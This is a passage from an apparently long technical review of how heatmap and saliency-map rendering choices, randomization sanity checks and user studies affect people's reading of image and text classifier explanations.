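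Enlarging a heatmap also adds detail. For a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 7 by 7 scores on many newer networks, so each score covers a cell 32 pixels wide. Between the centres of a cell with 0.80 and a neighbour with 0.10, bilinear interpolation lowers the score steadily. If the colour changes from yellow to green at 0.45, the boundary falls halfway between the two centres, wherever the outline of the photographed object is. A watermark 20 pixels wide can fit inside one cell, and the map then can't show whether the watermark or the grass around it raised the score. Drawing the cells as 49 plain squares would at least make the coarseness visible.

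### What common libraries do by default

Most people who draw a heatmap use their software's default settings. These differ a good deal between Captum, the SHAP library's image plot, and the official Keras example *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020). The details for SHAP's colour range come from a 2024 version of the code on the website of Snyk, a software-security company.

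| | Captum | SHAP | fchollet's Keras example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Takes absolute values | Keeps the sign, with zero in the middle | Sets negative scores to zero |
| Top of the scale | A cap set by the top 2% of the map's total | 99.9th percentile of the absolute scores in the figure | The map's highest score |
| Colours | White to dark blue | Blue and red, transparent at zero | Jet |
| Photograph | None, or grey under a half-transparent map | Grey, at 15% opacity | Full colour, plus 40% of the map's colour |
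| Legend | Only on request | Yes | No |

With Captum's defaults, the cat's face in the grid above would be mid-blue, darker than the dog's shoulder. The 2% in Captum's clipping rule refers to the sum of the scores, not the number of pixels. Suppose 1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 map, about 500 of them, hold half of the total. A cap at the 99th percentile gives all 500 the same colour. Captum's rule clips pixels from the strongest down until they account for 2% of the total, which takes about 20 pixels at most.

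Captum also adds up the three colour channels before taking absolute values. If a pixel's red channel scores +0.5 and its green channel −0.5, the two cancel and the pixel looks unimportant. A method that takes absolute values first gives the same pixel a score of 1.0. If a picture's scaling factor is below 0.00001, Captum warns that the picture may mislead, but a map that peaks at 0.02 is far above this limit. The warning also appears among the program's messages, so an auditor who receives only the picture won't see it.

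The half-transparent version runs into trouble on dark photographs. Captum's blue scale uses near-white for the lowest scores. At 50% opacity the extremes come out like this in RGB:

| | Over black | Over white |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | mid-grey (124, 126, 128) | white (251, 253, 255) |
| Highest score | near-black (4, 24, 54) | greyish blue (132, 152, 181) |

On a dark X-ray, the regions with no influence therefore turn grey and seem to glow, while the most influential region stays almost black. The highest score over a white area looks lighter than the lowest score over a black one, with a lightness (L*) of about 62 against 53. On a scale where darker means more, anyone who compares the two areas by lightness will get their order wrong.

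SHAP sets its color range from the scores of all the images and classes in a figure, so an auditor can fairly compare the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat", or for two photographs, within that figure. If the auditor draws the two photographs in separate figures, each gets its own range and their colors are no longer comparable. SHAP's documentation lists an argument for the colormap but none for fixing the range.

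The Keras example colours the coarse grid before enlarging it, so the enlargement blends colours instead of scores. Halfway between a blue cell with a score of 0.125 and a red cell with a score of 0.875, the score should be 0.5, which is green in jet. Blending the two colours gives purple instead, which isn't in jet. The example then adds 40% of the map's colour to the photograph without reducing the photograph's share.

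Another common choice is pytorch-grad-cam, a package that PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* recommends for diagnosing predictions during development and in production. A copy of its drawing code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, uses an ordinary weighted mix of photograph and map. AiTLAS, a library for satellite images, contains functions with the same names as the package's. These functions subtract each map's minimum, divide by the new maximum, enlarge the result and colour it with jet by default. They would therefore stretch the nearly uniform map with scores from 0.50 to 0.52 over the full rainbow, whereas the Keras example, which only divides, would leave it uniformly dark red.

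Other libraries show that none of this is technically necessary. DIANNA draws a legend with every heatmap and lets the user set the range. Julia-XAI defaults to batlow, a sequential colormap with even steps, and its clipping function cuts values off at the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles. Zennit scales each heatmap between its own minimum and maximum by default, but it also supports a symmetric scale and fixed limits.

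### The randomization tests of 2018

A more drastic test keeps the drawing settings fixed and replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the heatmap still looks the same, the auditor can't infer much from it about what the model had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights gave maps much like those of trained networks. They expanded this workshop paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which contains two tests.

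In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights remained. They drew a new map at each stage. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes.

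The second test scrambles the training labels instead of the weights. A network trained on scrambled labels can only memorise which image has which label. The test networks reached over 95% accuracy on the scrambled training set but did no better than guessing on new images. Their maps should therefore differ from those of a network that has learned what a zero looks like.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. On the network trained on scrambled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

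Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, fell in between. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its shape was still recognisable after several stages of randomization. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* measured how similar the maps were with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when it was calculated from absolute values, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the signs were kept.

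For example, suppose the trained network gives three pixels scores of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, and the random one gives them −0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1. Dropping the signs makes the orders match and raises the correlation to 1. The unsigned maps therefore appear to agree, even though the two networks give opposite signs to each of the two strongest pixels.

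The bird stays visible because these methods multiply by the image. A linear model, for example, gives each pixel *x* a weight *w* and adds up the products. Its gradient map is the list of weights, so random weights give white noise. Gradient × input multiplies this noise by the photograph, which produces a grainy copy where dark pixels stay near zero and bright ones stand out, whatever the weights are.

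Convolutional networks add outlines even without this multiplication. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyzes a network with a single layer, which slides one small filter over the image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby results were positive. Within an even area, the pattern of positive and zero results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted in a picture labelled "junco" may therefore conclude that the model relied on the outline, when it could have appeared just because the image has edges there. Adebayo and other colleagues later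 tested whether participants make this mistake.

### How much of the effect came from the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, published the first reply. They repeated the workshop paper's experiment on handwritten digits and traced the high correlations to two choices in the analysis.

One such setting was the use of absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomized networks fell to zero, and parts of an "8" in the pictures flipped from positive to negative.

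The other was the black background. Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that has the same value in the image and in the baseline. The baseline was black, and so are nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image. Every map of the same digit therefore has zeros in the same places, and these shared zeros count as agreement. If a share *p* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image works out at about

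$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. If two networks with nothing in common each produce an unsigned map of the same digit, we should therefore expect the maps to have a correlation close to 1.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation dropped sharply after the first layer was randomized and levelled off at about 0.4. To see what chance alone would produce, they multiplied the digits by random numbers, which gave an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining likeness therefore came from the image. They also note that their pictures, like most, scaled each map between its lowest and highest score, which hid how large the scores were. They therefore printed the sum of the scores under each map, and it shrank towards zero as the network became more random.

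The reply covers only Integrated Gradients on digits, and it does not claim that the method is trustworthy. The full paper, published some months later, reported both signed and unsigned correlations. It also included ordinary photographs, which, unlike the digits, are not mostly black, and the bird was still visible in the heatmaps. But by then both sides agreed that the signed scores of Integrated Gradients change immediately under randomization, while the unsigned picture does not. For this method, the error comes mostly from how the scores are drawn. That defence does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed under randomization.

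Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the image. They ran Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without the method's final step, which multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline. The image remained visible throughout the randomization when they kept this step, but without it the maps looked random from the third stage and were only about half as similar to the original. They recommend comparing the two versions to see how much of a map is just the photograph.

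However, leaving out the multiplication changes what the scores mean as well as how the heatmap looks. The scores now describe how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and they no longer add up to the change in the output. The experiment was also small, with one main image and averages over ten.

The result didn't carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained the language model BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as they randomized the first layer. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the program adds up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum, and the lists have no outlines to show through. So a coloured sentence is less likely than an overlay to look convincing merely because of the input.

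The most thorough criticism is about the measure of similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do well in tests of faithfulness, even though they do badly when researchers rank methods by how much randomization changes their maps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. It fell further when the patches were chosen by either of these methods than when they were chosen by plain gradients, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients.

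They give two reasons for the contradiction, and the first is that noise gets good marks. Many versions of the test use SSIM, an index of structural similarity that compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{2c + k}{v_A + v_B + k}$$

Here *m* compares the average scores of the two maps in the patch and is 1 when they are equal. The two *v*s are the variances of the scores, *c* is their covariance (how far the maps rise and fall together), and *k* is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and *k* is 0.0009, its usual value for scores between 0 and 1. If the covariance is 0.02, the fraction is about 0.51. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the fraction is about 0.01. An attribution method that ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep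 networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient maps score so well.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that Grad-CAM passes its tests and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. But measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's smooth maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two failing methods did.

The second reason is that a network with random top layers is not entirely random. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the top layers are randomized. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues show this for two groups of signals that feed one unit through random weights. If the groups are of equal size and every signal in the first is at least ten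 times as strong as any in the second, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive result is at most about 3%. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a faithful map had to stay similar too.

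This argument applies only when some lower layers remain intact, so it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's map still looked the same when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness test is also imperfect, because it relies on unnatural images. Several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods their argument favours. But they conclude only that the randomization test can show whether randomizing layers affects a map at all, and that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass.

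An auditor can use the control picture from this history, which is a heatmap of a network with random weights, drawn with the same settings as the trained network's heatmap. If the two look the same, the heatmap gives no reason to believe anything about the trained network. If they differ, the heatmap has passed only a minimal test.

### Preferences of the attribution methods themselves

Attribution methods have their own settings, which affect the heatmap before it is drawn. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied these settings and found that many methods were highly sensitive to them. Sometimes changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, produced a different map. LIME, for example, greys out random patches of the image, and the seed determines which ones. The usual measures of accuracy, averaged over a whole dataset, did not reveal the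 problem. An average can stay the same even when the map for the one image an auditor is viewing changes.

A method can also systematically favour certain inputs. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on text with tasks that no model could solve. In one task, each text was a random row of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each with different seeds, and the models did about as well as guessing on new texts. They then used six attribution methods to identify the most influential token (a word or punctuation mark) in each of 1,000 test texts. Since no position carried information about the label, an unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions first about equally often.

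They used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how unevenly the picks were spread. It is 0 if the picks are spread evenly and approaches 1 as they concentrate in one position. For example, a method that picked the first position in slightly more than half of the texts and spread its other picks evenly would score about 0.47.

| Attribution method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
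| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients without the multiplication | 0.11 | 0.16 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients treated positions more evenly but picked full stops more often than commas. Across the three artificial tasks, the average position bias in ModernBERT's maps was equal to or lower than in BERT's, but their lexical bias, a preference for particular words or punctuation marks, was higher.

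Part of this may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels can still rely on some position for no good reason. But the methods gave widely different results for the same networks, so the networks can't be the only source. For position, the method that differed most from the other five was also furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of task and model. For words and punctuation, this was true in four of the six. An auditor who runs several methods has some reason to distrust the one that differs most, though agreement among the rest doesn't prove them right.

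Kamp and colleagues also tried a task that the models could solve almost perfectly, recognising whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, shown in all six possible orders. If a method always picked its top token from the same sentence regardless of order, each position would get a third of the picks. With BERT, the top token was more often in the last sentence, mainly in texts without any causal statement. With ModernBERT, most methods came close to even shares. The biases were much smaller than in the unsolvable tasks, so position bias seems most dangerous where the model has no real evidence.

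Per-text normalization also does the most harm when a model is guessing. Every token may get a tiny score, but the display still colours the highest one at full strength. Two standard measures of faithfulness would not reveal the problem. One compares the model's output for the full text with its output for the top token alone, and the other compares it with the output for the text without that token. When Kamp and colleagues checked them on the unsolvable task, both were close to zero for all six methods, including the heavily biased plain gradient.

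## Experiments that changed how image heatmaps were drawn

To find out whether a drawing choice changes people's conclusions, researchers have to draw the same scores in different ways and compare people's judgments. Few have done this with saliency maps, and the most careful experiment deals with the narrow question of whether the highlighted area matches the object.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps

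Zhao and colleagues tested that question with 90 people, 41 of them college students and 49 recruited through the site Prolific. They ran Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and drew the resulting maps in three styles: masks cut off at a threshold, contour lines at five levels, and heatmaps on a scale from dark through red to bright yellow. Each participant saw only one style.

In each of 60 trials, the participant saw nine drawings of the same map. Masks differed in their threshold, contours in the score at which they started, and heatmaps in the upper and lower limits of their colour scale. A line marked the object, and the participant selected every drawing that captured it faithfully, or none. In early trials the researchers had shown one drawing at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended on the order of the drawings.

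People hardly disagree about a map that fits an object perfectly or misses it completely, so Zhao and colleagues picked doubtful cases. They cut each map off halfway between its lowest and highest score and compared the remaining area with the object. In a third of the trials the map covered too much. It included at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of the highlighted area lay on the object. In another third it covered too little: at least 75% of the highlighted area lay on the object, but this was at most 25% of the object. In the remaining trials both shares were between 35% and 65%. The measure of overlap was intersection over union:

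$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area shared by map and object}}{\text{area covered by either or both}}$$

Suppose an object fills 100 squares of a grid and the map highlights 400 squares, 80 of them on the object. The map covers 80% of the object, but only 20% of the highlighted area is on the object. The overlap is 80/420, or 0.19.

| | Mask | Contours | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra drawings accepted (of nine) if overlap rose from 0 to 1 | 4.36 | 8.53 | 7.96 |
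| Drawings accepted (of nine) when the map covered too much | 2.63 | 4.24 | 3.90 |

Style had no significant effect by itself, as the researchers expected for maps with very little overlap. But as overlap increased, acceptance rose almost twice as fast for contours and heatmaps as for masks. The slopes in the table are for a rise from no overlap to a perfect fit, but the selection rules limited overlap to about 0.48. For a more realistic rise of 0.2, people would accept 1.7 more contour drawings, 1.6 more heatmaps and 0.9 more masks. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, though participants found contours somewhat more mentally demanding.

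For one map of a polar bear, for example, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine drawings, while a participant who saw masks accepted three. The first participant apparently ignored the dim colour around the bear and the dark gap at its waist. In a mask, every visible pixel counts equally, so faint scores around the bear look as important as strong ones, and the gap cuts the bear in two.

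There was no correct answer to compare these choices with, so accepting more drawings doesn't mean better judgment, and in an audit it may be a bad sign. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 drawings when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little, and the contour and heatmap groups were the most lenient towards excess. But an auditor needs to notice excess to catch a problem like the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. If a map highlights the wolf and a large area of snow around it, a viewer may be satisfied because the wolf is included.

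Some of this leniency was reasonable, because the nine drawings showed the excess to different degrees. People tended to prefer higher thresholds, which hide the weaker scores around the object, when a map covered too much, and low thresholds when it covered too little. In heatmaps, the lower limit of the colour scale mattered most. Changing the width of the range made little difference as long as its midpoint stayed about the same.

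A developer can choose a threshold that makes a poor map look convincing. Suppose the wolf has scores around 0.9 and the snow around 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the mask shows both. With a threshold of 0.6, it shows only the wolf, although the scores and the model are the same. An auditor who receives only the second picture cannot see the evidence about the snow. Zhao and colleagues also built a prototype in which a designer moves a slider and sees how likely people are to agree that the map fits the object. This could help a designer avoid misleading settings or help someone find the most persuasive one.

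People also accepted more drawings when most of a map's scores were very high or very low, especially if the map covered too much. Maps with many intermediate scores look different at each setting, so fewer of their drawings fit. The number of accepted drawings varied considerably even among maps with similar overlap, so an automatic overlap score is a poor substitute for asking people.

The participants were laypeople who could compare nine settings, whereas an auditor usually sees one. They judged only whether a map fitted an object, not whether the classifier was sound. The experiment shows that drawing choices change an impression auditors often rely on, but it does not measure how often that impression leads them to misjudge a classifier.

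### Two colour schemes for X-rays of the spine

In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for fractures in 18 X-rays with help from a neural network. Surgeons had used CT and MRI scans to help label the X-rays, so the physicians' diagnoses, unlike impressions of fit, could be marked right or wrong. Each physician saw a Grad-CAM map with every X-ray and could drag a slider to reveal either image.

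The maps came in two colour schemes, and each physician saw only one. The traditional scheme ranged from red to blue regardless of what the network predicted. In the semantic scheme, red meant the network had predicted a fracture and blue meant it had predicted no fracture, and a stronger colour marked a more important area. A physician in an earlier study had suggested such a scheme because an ordinary heatmap does not show the prediction at a glance.

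The traditional scheme did better:

| Diagnoses compared | Lead of the traditional scheme (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 4.9 |
| X-rays with finer maps | 8.3 |
| X-rays with coarser maps | 5.6 |
| Physicians with less experience | 9.7 |
| Physicians with more experience | 4.1 |

If each group had eight physicians, 4.9 points correspond to seven diagnoses out of 144, or slightly less than one X-ray per physician. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Every physician read nine X-rays with finer maps and nine with coarser ones, so the overall lead should be the average of 8.3 and 5.6, which is about 7.0 points, or ten diagnoses.

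A bigger problem is that the groups also differed in how they received the network's prediction. Physicians with the traditional scheme were given it as text, while those with the semantic scheme had to read it from the colour of the map. The second group may have done worse because some of them missed or misunderstood the prediction. Blue was especially easy to misread because it usually marks the least important areas of a heatmap, but in the semantic scheme a strong blue marked the most important area whenever the network predicted no fracture.

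Famiglini and colleagues attribute the result to familiarity with the traditional colours. Familiarity may be part of the reason, and it would explain why the less experienced physicians showed the larger gap. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving both groups the verdict in words and changing only the colours.

The statistics also make the result look much more certain than it is. To calculate significance, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 100 from a set of 16 accuracy scores, one for each physician. Drawing the same 16 scores many times narrows the margin of error without adding information about other physicians. The published 95% interval for the overall lead is 4.4 to 5.4 points.

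An ordinary t-test gives a rough check. The paper reports Cohen's *d* of 1.009, which means that the gap between the groups is about as large as the typical spread among physicians within a group. With *n* = 8 physicians per group,

$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} = 1.009 \times 2 \approx 2.02$$

The result falls just short of the usual 5% significance level, which requires a *t* of about 2.14 here. The *p*-value is about 0.06, not the published 0.0001, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.1 points. The traditional scheme may well be better, but sixteen physicians are too few to tell. If the true lead in the experiment was ten diagnoses instead of seven, the evidence is a little stronger, but the conclusion still has the same problem.

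It is also unclear whether the two groups were equally skilled to begin with. Initial judgments would have shown whether one group was already ahead, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the physicians made any. According to the main text, they saw the map and the verdict from the start. However, the caption of the workflow diagram mentions an initial judgment before the final one, and the reported total of 576 evaluations is twice what 16 physicians would produce by judging 18 X-rays once. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether either scheme improved on the X-ray and verdict alone.

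The experiment also compared maps from the network's last convolutional layer with finer ones from the layer before it. The choice of layer changes the maps' scores as well as their appearance. Overall, accuracy was 4.1 points higher with the finer maps. It was 13.4 points higher when the network reported a fracture and 5.9 points lower when it reported none, though the latter difference was not significant. In one rare type of fracture, the finer map marked a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the coarser map mainly marked a bony projection at the back that was unrelated to the injury.

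However, the physicians saw finer maps for one set of nine X-rays and coarser maps for another. They rated the two sets as similarly complex, but one set could still have been easier for them or for the network. Confidence did not follow accuracy closely. Physicians with the semantic scheme were significantly more confident with finer maps, but their accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, which was not significant.

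### Three colormaps in a task at chance level

Labarta and colleagues had a much larger sample, 455 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 16 images with heatmaps from one attribution method (Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation). The study used three colormaps. BWR and coolwarm are both diverging blue-red scales, with coolwarm the softer of the two, and cividis is designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. For each image, participants judged whether the model's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work.

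The researchers found similar performance with all three colormaps, but people were right only 51.4% of the time. What that means depends on how many predictions were actually correct. The paper gives a recall of 0.696 and a specificity of 0.332. If recall is the share of correct predictions that people called correct, specificity is the share of wrong predictions that they called wrong. With a share *p* of correct predictions, overall accuracy is

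$$0.696\,p + 0.332\,(1-p) = 0.514$$

which gives *p* = 0.5. Half of the predictions were correct, so anyone tossing a coin would expect to be right 50% of the time. The average participant answered like this:

| | Called correct | Called wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 correct predictions | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 wrong predictions | 5.3 | 2.7 |

If the wrong predictions count as the faulty cases, people flagged 33% of the wrong predictions (the hit rate) and 30% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). They accepted about two thirds of the wrong predictions, which is a high rate of overreliance. If the researchers instead used recall for the wrong predictions, people were too suspicious rather than too trusting, but just as bad at telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

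The average score was near chance, and the spread of the scores gives no sign that a few skilled participants were mixed in with many who guessed. If everyone had answered the 16 questions by tossing a coin, the expected standard deviation would be 12.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 10.2 points.

The similar performance is therefore very weak evidence about colormaps. Changing the colours can't make people better at a task if the heatmap lacks the information they need, or if they aren't paying attention. A heatmap on a fish, for example, may look equally sensible whether the model predicted the right species or a similar one. To test the effect of colour, researchers would need a task that people can do reasonably well with at least one of the colormaps.

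Participants did not realize how badly they were doing. Their mean confidence of 73% was almost 22 percentage points too high, if they meant their ratings as probabilities. Some may have used 73% to mean only "fairly sure", but their performance did not justify that either. An auditor's confidence in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the heatmap has helped.

The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment were less confident than the others and found the task more effortful, although they performed about equally well. Labarta and colleagues report that cividis widened the gap in confidence and effort. They measured the gap with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither group tends to give higher ratings and 1 if everyone in one group gives higher ratings than everyone in the other. For confidence, the correlation was 0.30 with BWR, 0.46 with cividis and 0.52 with coolwarm.

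But these figures don't fit the sample sizes in the paper, which lists 377 people without impairments and 78 with impairments for every colormap. With equal samples, a larger gap should have a smaller *p*-value, but it was below 0.0001 for BWR and 0.0016 for cividis. The values for cividis and coolwarm would fit samples about a quarter as large as those listed, so the apparent widening of the gap may come from far fewer people. The published tests also compare people with and without impairments within each colormap, and don't directly compare colormaps.

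Only 55 of the 78 participants with impaired vision reported colour blindness. The others had low vision or another impairment that cividis was not designed to address. The results give no reason to avoid cividis, but they show that an accessible colormap does not guarantee that people with impaired vision will find a heatmap as easy to use as others do.

### How small is the effect of drawing?

Müller concluded in her review that visualization seems to have little impact, but only two of the studies she covered support this. One is the experiment on spinal fractures, where she points out that each design choice affected only one group of physicians. Finer maps helped those with more experience, and the traditional colours helped those with less. But the traditional colours were ahead in both groups, by 9.7 points among the less experienced and 4.1 among the more experienced. With so few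 physicians, the smaller difference could easily miss significance even if it was real.

The other study is *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), in which people predicted what an image classifier would answer. According to Müller, they did equally well with heatmap explanations and with blurred ones. Without explanations, people tended to assume that the classifier would see what they saw, especially in familiar categories. An explanation can correct this assumption by showing that the classifier used something unexpected, and either style may be enough to show that. The styles might not do equally well if an auditor had to spot a faint patch or compare the strength of two patches.

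Müller's selection criteria also excluded studies that asked participants to evaluate visualizations, and she does not cite the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The exclusion makes sense for a review of human performance, since judgments of fit have no right answer, but it leaves out the kind of study most likely to detect an effect of how heatmaps are drawn. Her conclusion is best read as describing two performance studies, one of them very small.

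She also notes that even badly distorted saliency maps often made little difference to people's performance, probably because many tasks did not depend on the information in the map. If people perform the same with a distorted map, a change of colormap will hardly affect them. Finding no effect is therefore informative only if the same experiment shows that people used the map. None of the experiments so far has combined a task that requires the map with a faulty model and a controlled change in the drawing.

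### Sliders, boxes and sketches

More recent studies of other displays have mostly looked at how people rate them. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. One version replaced the heatmap's colours with a mask that grew or shrank as the user moved a slider. Half of the participants said this kind of filtering made explanations less overwhelming, because they could control how much they saw. Some started with everything and removed detail, while others started with the most important parts and added more.

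Such a slider would partly solve the problem of the hidden snow, since an auditor could lower the threshold until it appeared. But at any single threshold, the mask still hides how scores differ within the visible area, so the auditor has to move the slider to find out. Panigrahi and colleagues did not report whether the slider improved accuracy, and participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with it. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) wanted a simpler control that switched the heatmap on and off over the original X-ray.

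A bounding box, a rectangle around the area in question, removes even more detail. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate several displays for chest X-rays from 1 to 5:

| | Bounding box | Heatmap | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.67 | 2.73 | 3.24 |
| Speed | 3.36 | 2.06 | 2.64 |
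| Practical use | 3.55 | 2.42 | 2.64 |

Participants also made more false diagnoses with heatmaps than with any other display. This is limited evidence in favor of boxes, because each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per display, so a single difficult X-ray could account for the difference. The two displays also showed different information. The boxes marked the location of a disease, much as a radiologist would, whereas the heatmaps marked what had influenced a network. The speed ratings are also opinions, since the study did not time the diagnoses.

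Boxes can mislead people when they leave an abnormality unmarked. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes from a computer-aided detection system. When the system had found the abnormality, all three did better with boxes. When it had missed something, two still did somewhat better with the display, but the third's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 16.7%. The percentages suggest that there were 12 such X-rays and that this radiologist went from eight right answers to two. The same radiologist had accepted 99% of the boxes when the system was right, and may have taken the absence of a box to mean that there was nothing to find. Three readers are too few to show how common this is. The study also did not include heatmaps, which might have shown a weak signal where the system drew no box.

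Whether people prefer boxes, masks or heatmaps also depends on what the display is for. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested displays for a model that answers questions about scanned documents. Eleven participants preferred a box for marking the answer, and five preferred a mask that darkened everything else. For showing which parts of the page were relevant to the question, most preferred a coloured heatmap to a mask. A box suits an answer in one location, while a heatmap can show several areas of different importance. The test did not establish which display led to better judgments.

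*SketchXplain* (2026) explained image classifiers with line drawings. In one task, participants looked for signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetrical shape or an irregular border. They found saliency maps and masked photographs less helpful than line drawings, partly because they could already see the mole's border in the photograph. But one sketching method, CLIPasso, placed its lines imprecisely. One participant noticed that its drawing cut the mole in half and wrongly took this as a possible sign of asymmetry.

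## Experiments with highlighted words and feature charts

Software usually shows a text's saliency map as shading behind the words, and feature panels shade their example texts the same way. For models that take tabular data, such as the entries in a loan application, software usually charts how much each entry contributed to the output. Neither display is laid over a photograph that could change its colours, but a word's length, meaning and position affect how strong its highlight seems.

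### Reading random highlights

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers short reviews with words highlighted in red. The highlights supposedly showed how a model had decided whether a review was positive or negative, with a deeper red for more important words. Participants rated how important one word in each of 150 sentences had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

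In fact, no model produced the highlights. A program drew every score at random, with new scores for each participant. This separates how people read the display from what they know about how models work. If the scores were real, people might rate long words higher because those words matter more to the model. But length is unrelated to random scores, so if people rate a long word higher than a short one in the same shade of red, the difference must come from the display or the reader.

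To separate the possible influences, Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. It treats each rating as the result of a hidden total:

$$\text{total} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{participant}$$

Each *f* is a smooth curve fitted to the ratings, so the effect of word length, for example, can rise and then fall. If a curve is flat, that factor has no effect. The last term allows for people who give everything a high rating. Cut points then turn the total into a rating. In this experiment, totals from 1.31 to 3.29 correspond to a rating of 3, and totals from 3.29 to 5.15 to a rating of 4. Suppose two words have the same colour and would both total 3.1, but the length of one adds another 0.4. Its total becomes 3.5, so its most likely rating rises from 3 to 4.

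Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. But several other factors also changed the ratings:

- Word length. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise probably comes from the larger patch of colour behind a longer word. The reason for the fall is less clear.
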